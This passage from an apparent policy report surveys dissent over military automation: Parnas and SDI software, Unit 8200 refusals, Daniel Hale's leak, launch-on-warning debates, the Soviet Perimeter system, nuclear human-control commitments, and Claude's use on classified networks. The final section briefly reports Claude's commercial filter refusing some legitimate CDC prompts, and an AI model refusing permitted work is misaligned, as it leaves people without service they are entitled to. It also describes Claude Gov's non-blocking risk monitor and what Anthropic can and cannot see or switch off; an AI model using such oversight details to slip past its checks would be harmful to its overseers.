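Lim also looked for articles arguing that political fear could corrupt military AI, a claim that would have been dangerous to print. Officers frightened by Xi Jinping's purges have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and their false reports could corrupt the AI systems that rely on them. PLA Daily discusses both fabricated reports and bad training data, but Lim found no article that blamed political fear for the bad data. Some officers may well have noticed the connection but not written about it because of the risk. Two of China's most senior generals, Zhang Youxia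 and Liu Zhenli, came under investigation in January 2026. Some analysts suspect that they had disagreed with Xi about the pace of modernisation, but no outsider has established why they were investigated.

The Chinese articles are therefore better evidence of technical worries than of opposition. They may still help a cautious officer, who can quote the official newspaper when asking for more tests. Lim suggests that insisting on human command also protects the standing of professional officers against encroachment by algorithms or politicians.

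### Parnas and the untestable shield

A consultant loses much less by resigning than an officer does. David Parnas, a prominent software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, had advised the US Navy for years and had no general objection to defence work. In 1985 he joined a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. The panel paid $1,000 a day. He resigned that June and explained why in a set of essays published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

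The shield's battle-management software would have had to detect missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and work out which targets had survived. Parnas thought engineers might write such a program, but nobody could ever justifiably trust it.

He began by arguing that software has no margin of safety. An engineer can make a bridge stronger than it needs to be, because a slightly weak beam usually causes only a slight problem, but one wrong instruction can disable a whole software system. A large program can also be in far too many states for anyone to test them all. Programmers normally make large systems dependable by correcting the faults that appear over years of use.

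The shield could not go through that process. Its designers would not know exactly what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like, and the Soviet Union could change them. A realistic test would require a full nuclear attack with the enemy trying to defeat the system. The battle would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, too soon to find and repair a fault. Mathematical proof could not replace such a test, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could be sure that the specification described the attack correctly.

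Parnas also thought an untrustworthy shield would be worse than useless. The United States would not dare to give up its missiles, and the Soviet Union would build more because it could not assume that the shield would fail.

The rest of the panel, the Eastport Group, disagreed. In its report that December, it argued that the software was feasible if the designers abandoned tight central control. Battle stations that worked largely independently would be simpler, one station's failure would not disable the others, and engineers could test a few stations and infer how the whole system would behave. Frederick Brooks, who had managed IBM's best-known operating system project, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason existing methods could not produce the software. Other supporters argued that even a shield that stopped only some missiles would complicate an attack.

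The panel's design met part of the objection, because independent stations limit how far a fault can spread. But if every station runs the same program, one mistaken assumption about decoys can defeat them all at once. Parnas's point also applies to a partial shield, because only realistic tests, which he said were impossible, could show that a system would stop 90 percent of missiles. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that such a system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time anyone used it in a real war.

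The programme continued for eight years after Parnas resigned and spent about $30 billion without deploying the shield. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the organisation and turned its attention to shorter-range missiles. Parnas had made the software problem hard to ignore, but the Cold War had ended, the space weapons were far from ready and the costs were enormous, so he can't take credit for the cancellation. His clearest effect on the programme was to make the panel explain how its design could be tested. The ambition has since returned. *Hegseth and Caine face 2nd day of questioning on defense budget* (Finley, Groves and Kinnard, 2026) reports that a Republican senator praised Trump's Golden Dome missile defence programme at the April 2026 hearing.

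Parnas could make his case publicly because it relied on general facts about software, not secrets. An analyst who resigns over the error rate of a classified targeting program cannot publish that rate. Some people who recently resigned from AI companies face a milder version of this problem.

### Refusals in Unit 8200

The most effective refusal in Israel's Unit 8200 was by a single lieutenant, known publicly only as A. In January 2003, after a suicide bombing in Tel Aviv, the army planned to bomb a building in Gaza linked to the Palestinian movement Fatah, and A was supposed to report when people were inside. He understood that the aim was to kill whoever was there, considered the order plainly illegal and withheld the information. The attack did not go ahead, and the army removed him from his post.

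His refusal worked because the strike depended on information that had to pass through him. If software had detected the occupants and sent the result straight to the air force, he could not have withheld it.

In September 2014, 43 reservists and veterans of Israel's Unit 8200 signed an open letter to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the heads of the army, saying they would no longer take part in operations against Palestinians. They objected mainly to mass surveillance of people who had nothing to do with violence, and to the use of private details, such as illness or sexual orientation, to pressure Palestinians into becoming informers. Some also described intelligence work that had led to the deaths of civilians. They did not object to automation as such.

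The army replied that it had no record of the abuses the signatories described and criticised them for going to the press before using internal channels. Moshe Ya'alon, the defence minister, said they would be treated as criminals, and more than 200 other reservists from the unit signed a letter condemning them. There is no public sign that the army changed its surveillance in response to the protest. It dismissed the signatories from reserve service in early 2015, and so lost the people most likely to question it from within.

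Israeli law gave them little support. Soldiers must disobey manifestly unlawful orders, but in 2002 the Supreme Court declined to recognise a right to refuse service only in the occupied territories. Its president, Aharon Barak, warned that soldiers with other politics would claim the same right when ordered to evacuate settlements. Some right-wing soldiers did refuse such orders when Israel withdrew its settlers from Gaza in 2005.

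The war that began in 2023 produced more protests. In April 2025 about 250 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200 backed a letter from air force reservists demanding the return of the hostages even if that meant ending the war. The air force letter did not announce a refusal to serve, but the army still moved to dismiss active reservists who had signed it. That June, 41 intelligence soldiers and officers said they would refuse to take part in the fighting in Gaza. They objected mainly to the purpose of the war, so these letters do not show how many people in the unit opposed its targeting software.

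American law is no more lenient toward selective refusal. A service member can seek discharge or non-combat duty as a conscientious objector, but only if they oppose war in any form. An analyst who accepts war but objects to a particular target-ranking program does not qualify.

### Daniel Hale and the price of leaking

As an Air Force intelligence analyst, Daniel Hale helped locate targets for drone strikes in Afghanistan. In 2014, while working for a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, he printed classified documents and gave some of them to a reporter. The Intercept published many of them in October 2015 as *The Drone Papers*.

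The most striking figures concerned Operation Haymaker, a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, its American airstrikes killed more than 200 people, only 35 of them intended targets. The military counted the others as enemies killed in action unless evidence later showed otherwise. Some were probably fighters rather than civilians, but the military could not have known how many, and its way of counting made its strikes look more accurate than it could prove. Other documents showed that strikes in Yemen and Somalia relied heavily on intercepted communications, with few people on the ground who could check them.

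Hale pleaded guilty to one count under the Espionage Act, and in July 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. Under the act, a defendant cannot argue that a disclosure served the public, so the court never had to decide whether Hale had exposed wrongdoing. The judge told him that he could have campaigned against drone strikes without taking any documents. Hale could have done so, but without the documents he could not have shown anyone the Haymaker figures. Gene Tate, the evaluator who went to the press over Baghuz, discussed only unclassified matters and was not prosecuted.

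In July 2016 President Barack Obama ordered the government to publish yearly figures on strikes outside war zones and the civilians they killed. The first release estimated that 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians. The figures addressed one of the questions raised by the leak, but campaigners had demanded them for years, and the accidental killing of two hostages in January 2015 had increased the pressure. Hale may have contributed to the change, but no public evidence shows that he caused it. Trump revoked the reporting requirement in March 2019, before Hale was sentenced.

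### How many officers share the doubts

Few people dissent publicly, but surveys suggest that their doubts are not unusual. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer and scholar, presented officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges with hypothetical AI-enabled weapons. He varied features such as human supervision and precision, then asked the officers how much they trusted and supported each weapon's use. In *AI and the future of warfare* (2023), he reported that they did not trust such weapons by default. Human oversight and better protection of civilians increased their trust. Some supported adopting weapons they did not fully trust, perhaps because they expected rivals to have them.

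Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked several hundred American troops trained to call in air strikes whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone in various situations. The troops preferred crewed aircraft, especially when friendly soldiers were close to the enemy. The drones in the survey had remote human pilots, so the result may understate the troops' reluctance to use a drone that picked its own targets. The survey is also several years old, and many soldiers have since watched drones transform the war in Ukraine.

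Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt asked hundreds of trainee officers at Australia's national defence academy whether they would deploy alongside robots with different degrees of independence. The trainees were less willing to deploy with more independent robots, and many objected to serving with one that could use lethal force without supervision. They also saw benefits, including less danger to their own troops.

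None of these samples represents a whole military, and the respondents were judging imaginary systems or their own hypothetical choices. A reasonable guess is that many officers, perhaps most, have reservations about unsupervised lethal weapons, and that fewer object to software that suggests targets for a person to approve. By comparison, the 43 signatories of 2014 were less than one percent of Unit 8200, which had several thousand serving soldiers and many more in reserve. But the surveys measured trust, and an officer can distrust a weapon without thinking it wrong to use or being willing to risk a career over it.

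### The case for keeping dissent private

Many officers think that public dissent does more harm than the policies it opposes. Generals, unlike elected leaders, do not answer to voters. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies civilian control of the military, argues that civilians have a "right to be wrong". On this view, an admiral who believes that a president is automating too quickly should say so in private and then carry out the decision. If he campaigns against it publicly, the president has a reason to choose the next admiral for loyalty and to keep officers out of sensitive meetings.

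The other concern is discipline, because a unit under fire cannot stop to debate whether each member approves of the software that found the target. Richard Kohn, a historian of civil-military relations, also objects to generals resigning in protest, because they can use the threat of resignation to coerce elected leaders. An enemy can also learn from leaks how to hide, and the leaker can rarely judge all the consequences.

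These arguments are strong against a serving general who tries to defeat a lawful policy, and against an analyst who decides alone which secrets to publish. They hardly apply to Parnas, a civilian who used no secrets and commanded nobody. They also do not rule out frank testimony, because Congress is part of civilian control. Before confirming senior officers, the Senate Armed Services Committee routinely asks them to promise to give it their personal views when asked, even if those views differ from the administration's.

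The case for private dissent also depends on leaders listening to it. By April 2026, Hegseth had fired about two dozen senior officers, according to Finley and colleagues. He said every dismissal was based on performance, and there is no public evidence that any of them followed an objection to AI. But an officer who doesn't know why a colleague was fired may conclude that raising a doubt privately with the secretary is no safer than raising it in public.

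## Keeping people in the nuclear launch decision

The record of private dissent over nuclear planning is unusually long because the United States has declassified many of the memos and retired Soviet officials gave frank interviews in the 1990s. Americans argued mostly about launch on warning. Soviet officials also considered a system that could launch missiles by itself after sensors detected nuclear explosions, in case nobody was left alive to give the order.

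### The minutes left for judgement

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. In the early 1960s, new American radars could give about fifteen minutes' warning of an attack, according to a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington. The think tank RAND estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch them.

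Subtracting seven minutes from fifteen leaves eight for operators to judge whether the radar was tracking real missiles, for commanders to compare its data with data from other sensors, and for someone to reach the president and explain the options. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different decades. Satellites that could detect missile launches later added time, but missiles launched from submarines could remove that extra time.

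| Source of warning or attack | Warning time | Left after seven minutes for launch |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, early 1960s | About 15 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| Satellites, 1970s | Nearly 30 minutes | Up to 23 minutes |
| Submarine-launched missiles, in a 1981 Pentagon study | 3.5 minutes before command centres came under attack | None |

The 1981 study found that no combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send out the order within three and a half minutes.

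Soviet engineers had also shortened every step of a retaliatory launch except the decision. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the Soviet missile force's control systems, described the sequence for *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995). Satellites would detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm the missiles' path about 14 minutes before impact. An order from Moscow then took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. Korobushin thought the system could still retaliate in time even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide.

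### The early American critics

Bombers can turn back if a warning proves false, but ballistic missiles can't. The staff who prepared papers for the National Security Council, the president's main forum on security policy, raised this difference during the "missile gap" scare, when the US feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. They thought it "questionable" that American doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles solely on information from a warning system. They also doubted that the radars then under construction could provide early warning with high confidence, and considered it essential to avoid launching missiles on a false alarm.

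Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the power to act on such doubts. In November 1961 he told a senator that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, and launch the bombers on alert and many of the missiles. He opposed launch on warning even though he thought it was possible. When General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, used it to justify a new warning satellite called MIDAS, McNamara was "furious", according to a witness. He reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary and John F. Kennedy was president, even if avoiding it required 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

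The figure of 10,000 missiles was an exaggeration, but McNamara's reasoning was sound. If enough missiles can survive an attack, the president can wait to find out whether it is real. McNamara decided against deploying MIDAS in August 1962, partly because stronger silos made early warning less important. He also thought MIDAS was too expensive and duplicated other systems, so his opposition to launch on warning may not have been the deciding factor. Several years later, more senior officials became convinced that the satellite could work and approved its development.

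By 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and ICBMs, were again considering "fire on warning". They worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from launching. They concluded that firing first was "the best military answer" but "politically unacceptable", though they expected the political objections to weaken as warning systems improved.

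Critics could point to false alarms from the warning systems of the time. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, reported that half of the initial alerts from one type of long-range radar were false. A new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year, but launch on warning would still depend on someone recognising that alarm as false every year.

Paul Nitze, a hawkish former deputy defense secretary, was a less likely critic. He feared the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. In 1970 he told a State Department official that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. But he also thought the United States might "be forced" into it if the missiles became vulnerable. One alternative was to abandon land-based missiles and rely on submarines, which are much harder to find.

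Launch crews were already practising launch on warning while officials debated whether to adopt it. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, recalled rehearsing it about a hundred times. He later became one of the policy's best-informed critics and wrote a study of command problems for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Pentagon classified the study so highly that, according to a newspaper headline, Blair himself could not see it.

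### Odom's memorandum

In October 1979 a "launch-under-attack" option for Minuteman missiles entered the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan. Officials often used "launch under attack" and "launch on warning" interchangeably. Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, who worked for President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote a memorandum that autumn calling the option "unwise".

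Odom's most basic objection was that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish whether Soviet missiles were heading for the American ones. Supporters could answer that different kinds of sensors would rarely make the same mistake. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, had called the chance of two systems reporting matching false alarms "infinitesimal". But this assumes that the systems remain independent until people read their data. A fault in the computer that combines the data could make the sensors appear to agree on an attack that none of them had detected.

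He also believed planners had given little thought to the targets. The option aimed the missiles at "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military sites. If the Soviet Union had already fired its missiles, destroying their silos would save few American lives, and the strike could provoke a "major Soviet response". The strike would have more military value if the Soviet Union had kept many missiles in reserve, but planners would need to know which silos were still full.

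His third argument was that using the quick option could weaken the main retaliation it was supposed to protect. If the president launched the Minutemen and ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, blast and radiation from the first warheads could destroy many of those that followed, an effect nuclear planners call fratricide.

Odom wanted Brzezinski to ask Defense Secretary Harold Brown to remove the option from the plan. The National Security Archive thinks the memo probably went no further than Brzezinski. The option stayed in the plan, and in the 1980s planners expanded it to include bombers and submarine-launched missiles.

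Odom was well placed to reach Brzezinski, but Brown and the military controlled the plan. Odom's memo also arrived when the option was already in it, so to act on even a clear warning from the White House staff, Brown would have had to reverse work his department had just completed.

### The false alarm of November 1979

On 9 November, a few weeks after Odom wrote, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado displayed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the plane meant to carry the president during a nuclear war, without Carter on board. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, saw no attack, and called off the alert within minutes.

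The incident supports both sides of the argument. Odom was right to distrust the warning system, since it had shown an attack that did not exist. But the sensors were working, and people exposed the error quickly because they had the sensors' original data as well as the computer's summary. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused more false displays, and officers again recognised the mistake.

Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, wrote after the November alarm that false alerts were not rare, and added, "There is a complacency about handling them that disturbs me." Catching repeated false alarms can show that the safeguards work, but it can also lead people to expect every alarm to be false, which would make them slower to recognise a real one.

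### The deterrence case and Reagan's directive

The Pentagon wanted the option as a deterrent. Soviet leaders would have less reason to attack if they thought the United States might fire its missiles before Soviet warheads could destroy them. Brown had made this argument in 1970, before he became defense secretary, when he wrote that a capability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the Minutemen "relatively risky and unattractive". The United States did not have to intend to launch on warning, because the benefit came from Soviet uncertainty.

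RAND analysts recommended developing the capability to launch missiles on warning of an attack without declaring a policy of using it. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational to the Soviets". Fred Iklé, the head of the government's arms control agency, called launch on warning "accident prone" and "dangerous" at the same meeting. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger replied that command arrangements could ensure that no missile left without presidential authority.

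Kissinger's safeguard would stop an officer from launching without permission, but a president could still give permission because of a false alarm. The Pentagon's own analysts worried about this. In a 1978 study, they accepted that the option could strengthen deterrence, but rejected it as a substitute for less vulnerable missiles. They accepted that a president could make the decision within minutes, but thought that no president should have to "as a matter of policy".

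Ronald Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13, issued in October 1981, combined the two positions. It barred the United States from relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but required it to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. Bombers also had to be ready to take off on warning, because they could be recalled. The National Security Council's planners had drawn the same distinction between bombers and missiles about two decades earlier.

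The directive did not remove launch under attack from the war plan, and nothing in the public record connects its wording to Odom's memo. The critics seem to have helped keep the United States from openly depending on launch on warning, though it retained the capability. George W. Bush, as a candidate, criticised keeping nuclear weapons on high alert, and Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launch under attack, but neither changed the posture. The National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon.

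### Why Soviet commanders planned to wait

Soviet leaders also had objections. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports testimony that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin opposed launch on warning and "very categorically prohibited" officials from discussing it. In a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had to press a button to order a simulated retaliation. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev turned pale and repeatedly asked the defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise.

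Accounts differ on how far these fears shaped the launch procedure. Korobushin told Hines that his main aim had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. But Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet commission that coordinated weapons development, wrote that an order to launch could come only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project, which published his notes, points out that other writers had often confused this practice of launching while an attack was under way with launch on warning.

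*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) offers a way to reconcile much of the testimony. The system could technically have launched on warning alone, but its normal procedure did not rely on this. After an alarm, the military would contact the top leaders, who could issue a "preliminary command". This command connected the channels that would carry a launch order, which were physically disabled in peacetime, but it did not fire any missiles. The General Staff, the military's central headquarters, would then wait for confirmation, normally from sensors that detected nuclear explosions.

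This caution had practical reasons as well as moral ones. Soviet radars were mostly on the country's own territory and detected incoming missiles late. In the late 1960s a government commission recommended building missiles and communications that could survive an attack. Under the assumptions in one later document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet leaders did not have to fire quickly to keep that threat credible.

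The record of Soviet false alarms also shows why waiting mattered:

| Date | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | A fault sent an alert order to about 30 missile command centres | Only one centre put its unit on alert |
| January 1978 | A radar commander ran a simulated Chinese attack for a visiting official without telling headquarters | Headquarters cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact |
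| March 1979 | A computer treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as real | Nobody started the launch procedure |
| September 1983 | Satellites reported several American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false |
| January 1995 | Radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket | Russia did not launch, although accounts differ on how far the warning went |

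The best-known false alarm happened in 1983, when a computer misread a satellite's signals in difficult lighting. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, doubted the alarm because he couldn't find the missiles in the satellite's images. He also thought a real American attack would involve many more missiles, and he knew the new system was unreliable.

Podvig thinks the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently reached the General Staff automatically, and others there would probably have recognised it as false. Even if they had believed it, their most serious immediate step would have been the preliminary command. Petrov's judgement still mattered because his report gave the people above him a reason to disregard the computer. They would have depended on the computer much more if the procedure had been hurried.

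### Perimeter and the Dead Hand

Waiting for explosions was also risky because the first ones might kill everyone who could order retaliation. Soviet engineers responded with Perimeter, a backup system built around "command missiles" that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. After launch, they would send orders directly to surviving nuclear missiles, even if an attack had destroyed normal communications. The United States had a similar system, in which a person had to launch the transmitting missile.

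Accounts differ on whether Soviet command missiles also needed a person to launch them. In the fully automatic version, often called the Dead Hand, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions, the system would fire the command missiles without further human action. In the other version, duty officers in a protected command post would decide whether to fire them.

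Much of the evidence comes from people who worked on Soviet nuclear forces, and they disagree.

| Witness | Position | Account of the automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Andrian Danilevich | Senior General Staff specialist in nuclear strategy | Officials considered it but rejected it as too dangerous |
| Vitaly Katayev | Adviser on strategic weapons to the Communist Party leadership | It existed, and the command missiles were operational by the early 1980s |
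| Varfolomei Korobushin | General responsible for missile control systems | It existed, but leaders would switch it on only in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of the main missile research institute | He helped design it, but the military leadership rejected it |
| Valery Yarynich | Missile force officer and specialist in nuclear command | Perimeter existed, with duty officers making the final launch |

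Danilevich contradicted himself in his interview. He first said that the Soviet Union had built missiles to signal the "automatic use" of its remaining weapons after a nuclear attack. When Hines asked specifically about the Dead Hand, he said that "automation is automation", that such a system could start an accidental war, and that the idea had not been put into practice. He may have meant at first that the transmission was automatic, while a person still launched the command missile.

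Katayev's account is harder to interpret that way. He said a command missile could be fired either by an order from the central command or by local sensors after leaders had removed a block. However, he advised on weapons policy and procurement, so he might have known that engineers had designed the sensor trigger but not whether duty crews ever used it. Korobushin, who had more direct experience of the equipment, told Hines in 1992 that there was "no need for anyone to push a button".

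Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior military leader, had rejected the automatic trigger on Korobushin's advice. But Korobushin later told an American interviewer that this system was in service. He may have wanted to make Russian retaliation seem certain, or Surikov may have been wrong about the outcome.

Yarynich's version best fits the later documentary evidence. In his 2003 book, which Podvig relies on for much of the procedure, the preliminary command authorises a reserve command post to launch if it confirms nuclear explosions and establishes that it has lost the leadership and the General Staff's main command centre. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) summarises a Wired article in which the final decision falls to one man in a hidden bunker.

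Hines concluded that the command missiles were very probably in service, but that the automatic trigger might not have gone beyond design or a prototype. Podvig has since cited Soviet documents showing that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, that too few leaders supported it, and that the system never operated in that mode. These documents are stronger evidence than recollections from the 1990s. The Soviet Union therefore probably built Perimeter but rejected the fully automatic version, Dead Hand.

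Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the duty officers had. An officer under strict orders to launch when three lights came on would use less judgement than one who could investigate the signals and refuse. An exercise also could not show what someone would do after apparently losing contact with the whole government.

Blair (1993) called Perimeter a "doomsday machine" after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. He warned that no one could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it would clearly rise in a crisis. Yarynich argued that Perimeter could also make a crisis safer. A leader unsure about a warning could activate the system and wait, confident that the country could still retaliate if the warning proved true and the leader died.

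Perimeter can reduce the pressure on a leader to act on a false warning, but it gives people in a bunker responsibility for judging whether the leader is dead. It did little to deter the United States while it was secret. Soviet officials discussed announcing during a crisis that an automatic mode had been activated, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. But the military did not even tell the chief Soviet arms negotiator that Perimeter existed.

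### What kept people in the Soviet system

Danilevich said that automatic retaliation could cause an accidental war, and that it was unnecessary because better warning systems and faster missiles had given leaders time to confer. The second reason is hard to accept as the main explanation for a decision in the 1980s. The Soviet warning satellites formally entered service only in December 1982, and produced Petrov's false alarm nine months later. They also did not solve the problem that Soviet radars detected an attack late.

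Survivable weapons better explain why the Soviet Union kept people in the launch decision. Danilevich himself mentioned mobile missiles, submarines and several backup command centres. These allowed the Soviet Union to threaten retaliation without leaving the final launch decision to sensors. Perimeter's duty officers did the same, because engineers could protect a small crew underground.

The objection to automatic launch still mattered, because survivable missiles allowed the Soviet Union to keep people in the decision but did not require it to. Engineers had designed an automatic trigger, and at least some senior officials supported it. Surikov's account and the documents both indicate that others did not. Most likely, leaders rejected the trigger because they feared an accident, and were able to do so because they had alternatives. No published minutes identify who made the decisive argument.

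### An American Dead Hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed in War on the Rocks that the United States consider building its own version. They repeated the familiar argument that missiles and command centres were vulnerable, and added that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly very fast and can manoeuvre, could shorten the response time even further and leave a president too little time to act. They suggested that an AI system could detect an attack and direct a response that leaders had chosen in advance.

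The proposal addresses a real risk, since an enemy might be more tempted to attack if it believed it could kill the president before any order went out. A response chosen calmly in advance could also be wiser than one chosen in six frightening minutes. But nobody can specify every possible attack beforehand, and a system that retaliated after a false alarm would start the war it was meant to prevent. The United States also has less need for an instant response than the proposal suggests, because it keeps missile submarines at sea that an attacker would struggle to destroy.

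Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first leader and by then the head of the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea a month later. He said that nobody supported bringing AI into the department more strongly than he did, but that he would not extend it to nuclear command and control, which he called the ultimate human decision.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, took a similar position in 2024. He wanted AI to help his staff process information and give leaders more time, but said people must never let it decide for them. The commanders therefore accepted some uses of AI in the nuclear system, as long as people made the decisions.

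### The current rules

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In December 2024 Congress adopted a narrower statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, under which AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

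| Commitment | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Human involvement in informing and carrying out a decision | Which actions count as critical, and whether a later administration keeps the promise |
| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | Human action in carrying out the president's decision | How much AI may shape the warning the president receives |
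| US-Chinese statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Definitions, inspections and penalties |

The 2024 law is a statute, so an administration can't repeal it the way it can replace a posture review. The presidential memorandum of June 2026, which ordered faster adoption of AI across the military, therefore leaves the law in place. But the law only states a policy. It doesn't set a criminal penalty or give officers a new way to challenge a particular system. A 2023 bill that Congress did not pass would have gone further by denying money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

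Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had publicly agreed on this. Agreement was probably easier because neither government had to give up a known capability. Neither can inspect the other's command software. The statement may be most useful inside each country, where an officer who objects to an automatic system can cite the leader's own words.

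Russia did not join that statement. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies. In November 2024 Russia extended this to a mass launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. The geography that made Soviet planners wait has not changed, and Podvig cautions that the doctrine's wording may be meant to create uncertainty and does not prove that Russia would normally launch before an explosion.

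Wider agreement has been hard to reach. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. A government that has promised to keep human control might still oppose such a resolution because it doesn't want other countries to define what that control requires.

The hardest question for the current rules is what happens before the president decides. AI could help operators distinguish missiles from harmless objects and might catch errors like the one in 1983. It could also combine the sensors' data into a confident assessment that nobody has time to check against the original data. Engineers cannot train or test the AI on real nuclear attacks, a problem David Parnas identified in missile-defence software. In 1979 and 1983, people caught the mistakes by looking at data directly from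 the sensors. None of the commitments in the table guarantees that the officers on duty will still be able to check that data.

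## Frontier AI models in military and intelligence use

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Unlike Patriot, which was built to shoot down aircraft and missiles, or Perimeter, which was built to relay launch orders, they have no single fixed use. A company trains one mainly for businesses and the public, and an agency can then use it to translate an intercepted call, write code, summarise a field report or suggest a target. The company can also attach conditions to the sale, so it too can object to how the model is used. In early 2026 the Pentagon told its AI suppliers to drop such conditions, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two.

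### How Claude reached classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how they approved it. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. Before anyone uses a new model in operations, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the models check its security, test it with prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its answers with people's.

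After that, Anthropic can't read the government's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The model doesn't change by itself either. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the agencies repeat their tests before they replace the old one. Most of this comes from a declaration by an Anthropic executive, but the government offered no evidence against it and relied on part of it.

The commercial version of Claude comes with software that can detect harmful requests and sometimes block them. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't block them, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The company's remaining influence comes from how it trained the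 model and from a usage policy, a contract term it has no technical means of enforcing.

Manson told Hendrix that the military used Claude inside the Maven Smart System in the war on Iran. Other uses of AI are less directly connected to strikes. The Associated Press reported that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command told Congress his troops used AI "bots" during that war to turn top secret intelligence into secret versions within seconds, so that drone operators could see it. Such a bot could expose a source by leaving in too much detail, or make an operator too confident by cutting a caveat.

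### Which reviews apply

Most checks on a frontier model concern its maker, hosting or general performance. Weapons reviews usually don't apply to it.

| Check | What it examines | Whether it covers a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Whether a company can hold secrets | Yes, through the maker |
| Cloud authorisation | Whether the hosting protects data | Yes |
| Evaluation before deployment | Security and answers to realistic prompts | Yes, for each new model |
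| Accreditation by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Models that work with images and maps | Not for language models |
| Independent operational testing | Performance with troops in realistic conditions | Only within a programme that the test office oversees |
| Legal review of weapons | Whether a weapon is lawful | Only as part of a weapon |
| Senior review | Whether an autonomous weapon allows enough human judgment | Only as part of such a weapon |

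A model that recommends buildings to bomb can therefore enter service without the lawyers' weapons review or the under secretaries' approval. Lawyers may still advise on each strike and analysts may still vet each target, but they are judging a single building, not the software's error rate.

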